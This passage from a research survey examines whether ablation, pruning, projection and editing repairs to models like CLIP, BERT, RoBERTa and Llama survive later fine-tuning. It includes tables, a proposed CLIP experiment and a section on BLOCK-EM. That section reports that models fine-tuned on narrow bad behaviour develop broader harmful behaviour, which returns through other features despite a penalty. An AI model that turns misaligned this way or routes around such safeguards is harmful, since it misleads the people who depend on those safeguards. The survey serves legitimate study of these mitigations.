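Ablation can even strengthen the pressure to relearn the removed feature. In the invented CLIP example, ablating the location head lowered the total for a hard-to-see waterbird on water from 1.4 to −0.6. With the standard logistic loss, each image's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + *e*^total). This factor rises from 0.20 to 0.65 for that image and falls from 0.55 to 0.20 for the clearly visible waterbird on land. Nearly all the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on water, so if many of them were hard to see, fine-tuning on that set would strongly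 encourage the model to use the background again. If the training set had balanced backgrounds, they would not predict the label, and this pressure would largely cancel out.

### Relearning location names

The most direct test of relearning after pruning is Lo, Cohen and Barez's *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They used DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, all small by current standards. (The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover 12 layers, which fits the smallest version.) They trained each model for three epochs, or passes through the data, to tag names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked neurons by the absolute difference between their average activation on location names and on other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs.

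F1 combines how many names the model finds with how many of its tags are right, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over three runs:

| F1 on all names | Intact | Pruned | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

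Pruning removed almost all of DistilBERT's ability to tag names, but retraining restored most of it within two epochs. In one run on location names alone, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941 after two epochs. Results for person names were similar. The initial training, pruning and retraining together took about an hour on one GPU.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning the location neurons did much less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking doesn't seem to have found the neurons this model relied on most. The retrained model also performed better than the original, perhaps because the original had only three epochs of training. Training the unpruned model for another eight epochs would have shown how much of the gain came from recovery rather than extra training.

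Lo and colleagues also looked at where the concept reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded most to location names before pruning and 9% after retraining. Layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%, making it the largest of the six layers. In GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across layers. The paper describes a similar move to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but its tables give inconsistent figures for the last layer's share in the intact model, 26% and 7%.

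The paper suggests that some neurons were "primed" for relearning because they already responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron in layer 5 took on part of the removed concept while keeping part of its old role. Before pruning, it responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Bronze" again, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

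The evidence for priming in general is weaker. Lo and colleagues compared each neuron's top words before and after retraining, so a neuron that hardly changed would also score as similar. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above the paper's threshold whether or not they had relearned locations. For person names in DistilBERT, the last two layers responded most strongly after retraining, but their average similarity to their old roles was only 0.11 and 0.04. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

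These results show that a model can relearn a concept quickly when training rewards it. Here, the training data labelled over 7,000 location names, and the model could not do its task without recognising them. In contrast, training rewards using a background or a person's gender only to the extent that it helps predict the label beyond what the proper evidence already provides. Lo and colleagues also pruned half the neurons, whereas a repair may remove a few heads. A repaired model would therefore have more capacity left to relearn the feature, but training might reward relearning it less.

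### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Two older studies tested whether reducing a bias in a model carries over to new tasks. Both used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model typically fine-tuned as a classifier.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied hate-speech classifiers that flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They first trained RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for relying on words that name a group. They then discarded the final classifier and fine-tuned the rest on other data without the penalty. The two datasets contain posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The bias measure adds up how far each group's rate of false alarms is from the overall rate, on 77,000 template sentences:

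| Bias (lower is better) | Gab, then other Gab posts | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| First dataset without penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First dataset with penalty | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty during the final training | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Debiasing survived best when the new posts came from the same source, where the bias score was 7.7 points lower than after the same two-stage training without a penalty. Across datasets, the differences were only 1.8 and 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. In a second test, on newspaper sentences that mention a group without hatred, accuracy was 4 to 9 points higher with the penalty in all three cases. Penalising the model during the final training still reduced the bias score far more than penalising it only in the first stage.

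In a baseline close to ablating and then training, Jin and colleagues set RoBERTa's input vectors for the group words to zero before fine-tuning. On the Gab data, this lowered bias from 20.0 to 12.0, but F1 also fell from 49.6 to 43.8. When they zeroed the vectors for words common in African American English, accuracy on harmless tweets in that dialect fell from 78.8% to 62.4%. Unless a developer freezes them, zeroed vectors can become nonzero again during fine-tuning, because gradients from later layers update them every time the word appears. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

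Freezing the whole debiased model and training only a new classifier didn't reliably preserve the benefit either. It lowered bias from 12.2 to 7.8 when the second dataset was Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when it was Stormfront. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple spurious cues.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, projected a gender subspace out of RoBERTa's word embeddings before fine-tuning. They then trained the model to predict 28 occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The projection reduced the pre-trained model's tendency to link pronouns with occupations, but barely changed the fine-tuned classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".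 Even when they subtracted 50 times the normal amount, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.96 with that of the untreated model.

A likely reason is that the model relearned the bias from the new data. A RoBERTa model trained from random weights, which had no earlier biases to inherit, developed nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.93). In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's training biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on women. Reducing the original model's bias by about as much as the projection did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that success.

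Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation had little effect on the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing doesn't change the contexts in which words appear, so other cues to gender remain. A developer who fine-tunes a repaired model therefore can't assume that equal group sizes will stop it from relearning the bias.

The two studies are compatible because Jin and colleagues trained the model not to use certain words in a task much like the later one, while Steed and colleagues edited a representation before the model had learned the task. Ablating a pretrained model is more like Steed and colleagues' approach, so the poor durability of that approach is a reason for concern. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) gives more weight to pretraining. It found that debiasing transferred between variants of a model and concluded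 that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning.

### Edited facts in newer models

Recent work on editing facts in language models provides a rough analogy for whether removal survives further training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, changed models' weights to insert new facts, then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. Across 254 configurations, the edits usually decayed, but by widely varying amounts. After 1,000 edits with the AlphaEdit method, the success rate of the edits in Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% with LoRA fine-tuning and to 24% with full fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits with the MEMIT method, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate in GPT-J only from 99.1% to 98.7%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on unrelated data can damage edits, depending on the editing method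 and the task.

Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning didn't preserve the edits. In one test on Llama 2 with 1,000 edits, edit success fell from 100% to 91% after fine-tuning every layer, but to 60% after fine-tuning only the unedited layers. Cheng and colleagues think that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one, which disrupts knowledge spread over several layers. Freezing an ablated head or its layer may likewise fail to keep a spurious feature removed.

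Knowledge editing is an imperfect analogy, because a model can lose an edit without recovering the original fact. One model, edited to place a person's workplace in Philadelphia instead of Paris, answered "London" after fine-tuning. An inserted fact can fade because nothing in the new data supports it, but a removed spurious feature returns only if some component carries it again. Machine unlearning is a closer comparison, and unlearned models have often recovered supposedly forgotten material after a little further training.

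### Removing the feature during fine-tuning

A developer can also keep the model from using the feature while it learns the new task. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, called concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer identifies a direction *v* for the unwanted concept and projects it out of the activations, as ROBIN does, but throughout fine-tuning.

With the projection on, later layers receive no information along *v*, so training can't teach them to use it. The gradient that flows back through the projection also loses its part along *v*, so it gives earlier layers no signal to write more there. But the weights that already read *v* hardly change, because their input along *v* is zero, and the old reliance can return if the developer turns the projection off after training. The method is therefore better suited to preventing new reliance on a feature than to removing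 existing reliance, unless the projection stays on. The model can also still use other directions that correlate with the concept.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested a softer constraint and trained long enough to see it fail. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, starts to behave harmfully elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they looked for sparse autoencoder latents that could cause the wider misbehaviour when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. During fine-tuning they then added a penalty:

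total loss = task loss + *λ* × average of Σ max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

Here *z* is a latent's activation in the model being trained and *z*₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If *z*₀ is 0.5 and *z* rises to 0.8, the latent adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. If *z* falls to 0.4, it adds nothing. (For latents that normally suppress the misbehaviour, the penalty applies to decreases instead.)

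Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on a fixed list of latents reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. But when training continued for much longer, the misalignment came back even though the penalty was still on. They found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers to produce the same behaviour. This shows why blocking a fixed list of latents may work for a short fine-tuning run and fail in a longer one, although the method was a penalty rather than an ablation and didn't target a spurious feature in the input.

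Training methods can target a spurious feature without choosing components. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds with added loss terms that separate the bird from its background. Worst-group accuracy was 23% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for a convolutional version of CLIP and 32% higher for a transformer version, with the same average accuracy. *RobustDebias* (2026) changes the training objective for language models and reports that bias stays fairly steady during phased fine-tuning, even when the dataset is much larger.

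### Ablating after the last training step

The simplest way to avoid relearning is to rank and ablate the components after training is finished. Yeo and colleagues used this order when they edited CLIP's heads beneath a classifier already trained with JTT. The ranking then applies to the model that people will use, and no later training can undo the repair. But the developer has to repeat the ranking, the ablation and the tests for collateral loss after every update. Someone who releases an open model can't enforce this order, because other people will fine-tune it.

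No study discussed so far has ablated attention heads to remove a spurious feature, fine-tuned the model afterwards and measured worst-group accuracy again. The durability of the CLIP repairs is therefore unknown. The experiment would be cheap, since CLIP and Waterbirds are both small. It would need at least four versions of the same model, all fine-tuned in the same way:

1. The intact model.
2. The model with the chosen heads' value weights zeroed but trainable.
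3. The model with the chosen heads deleted.
4. The model with the same number of random heads deleted.

If the background misled version 2 much more than version 3 after fine-tuning, the zeroed heads had probably relearned the feature. If it misled both versions as much as it misled the intact model, other components had learned the feature, and deletion had given no lasting protection. Repeating the test with balanced backgrounds would show how much of the relearning came from the new data.
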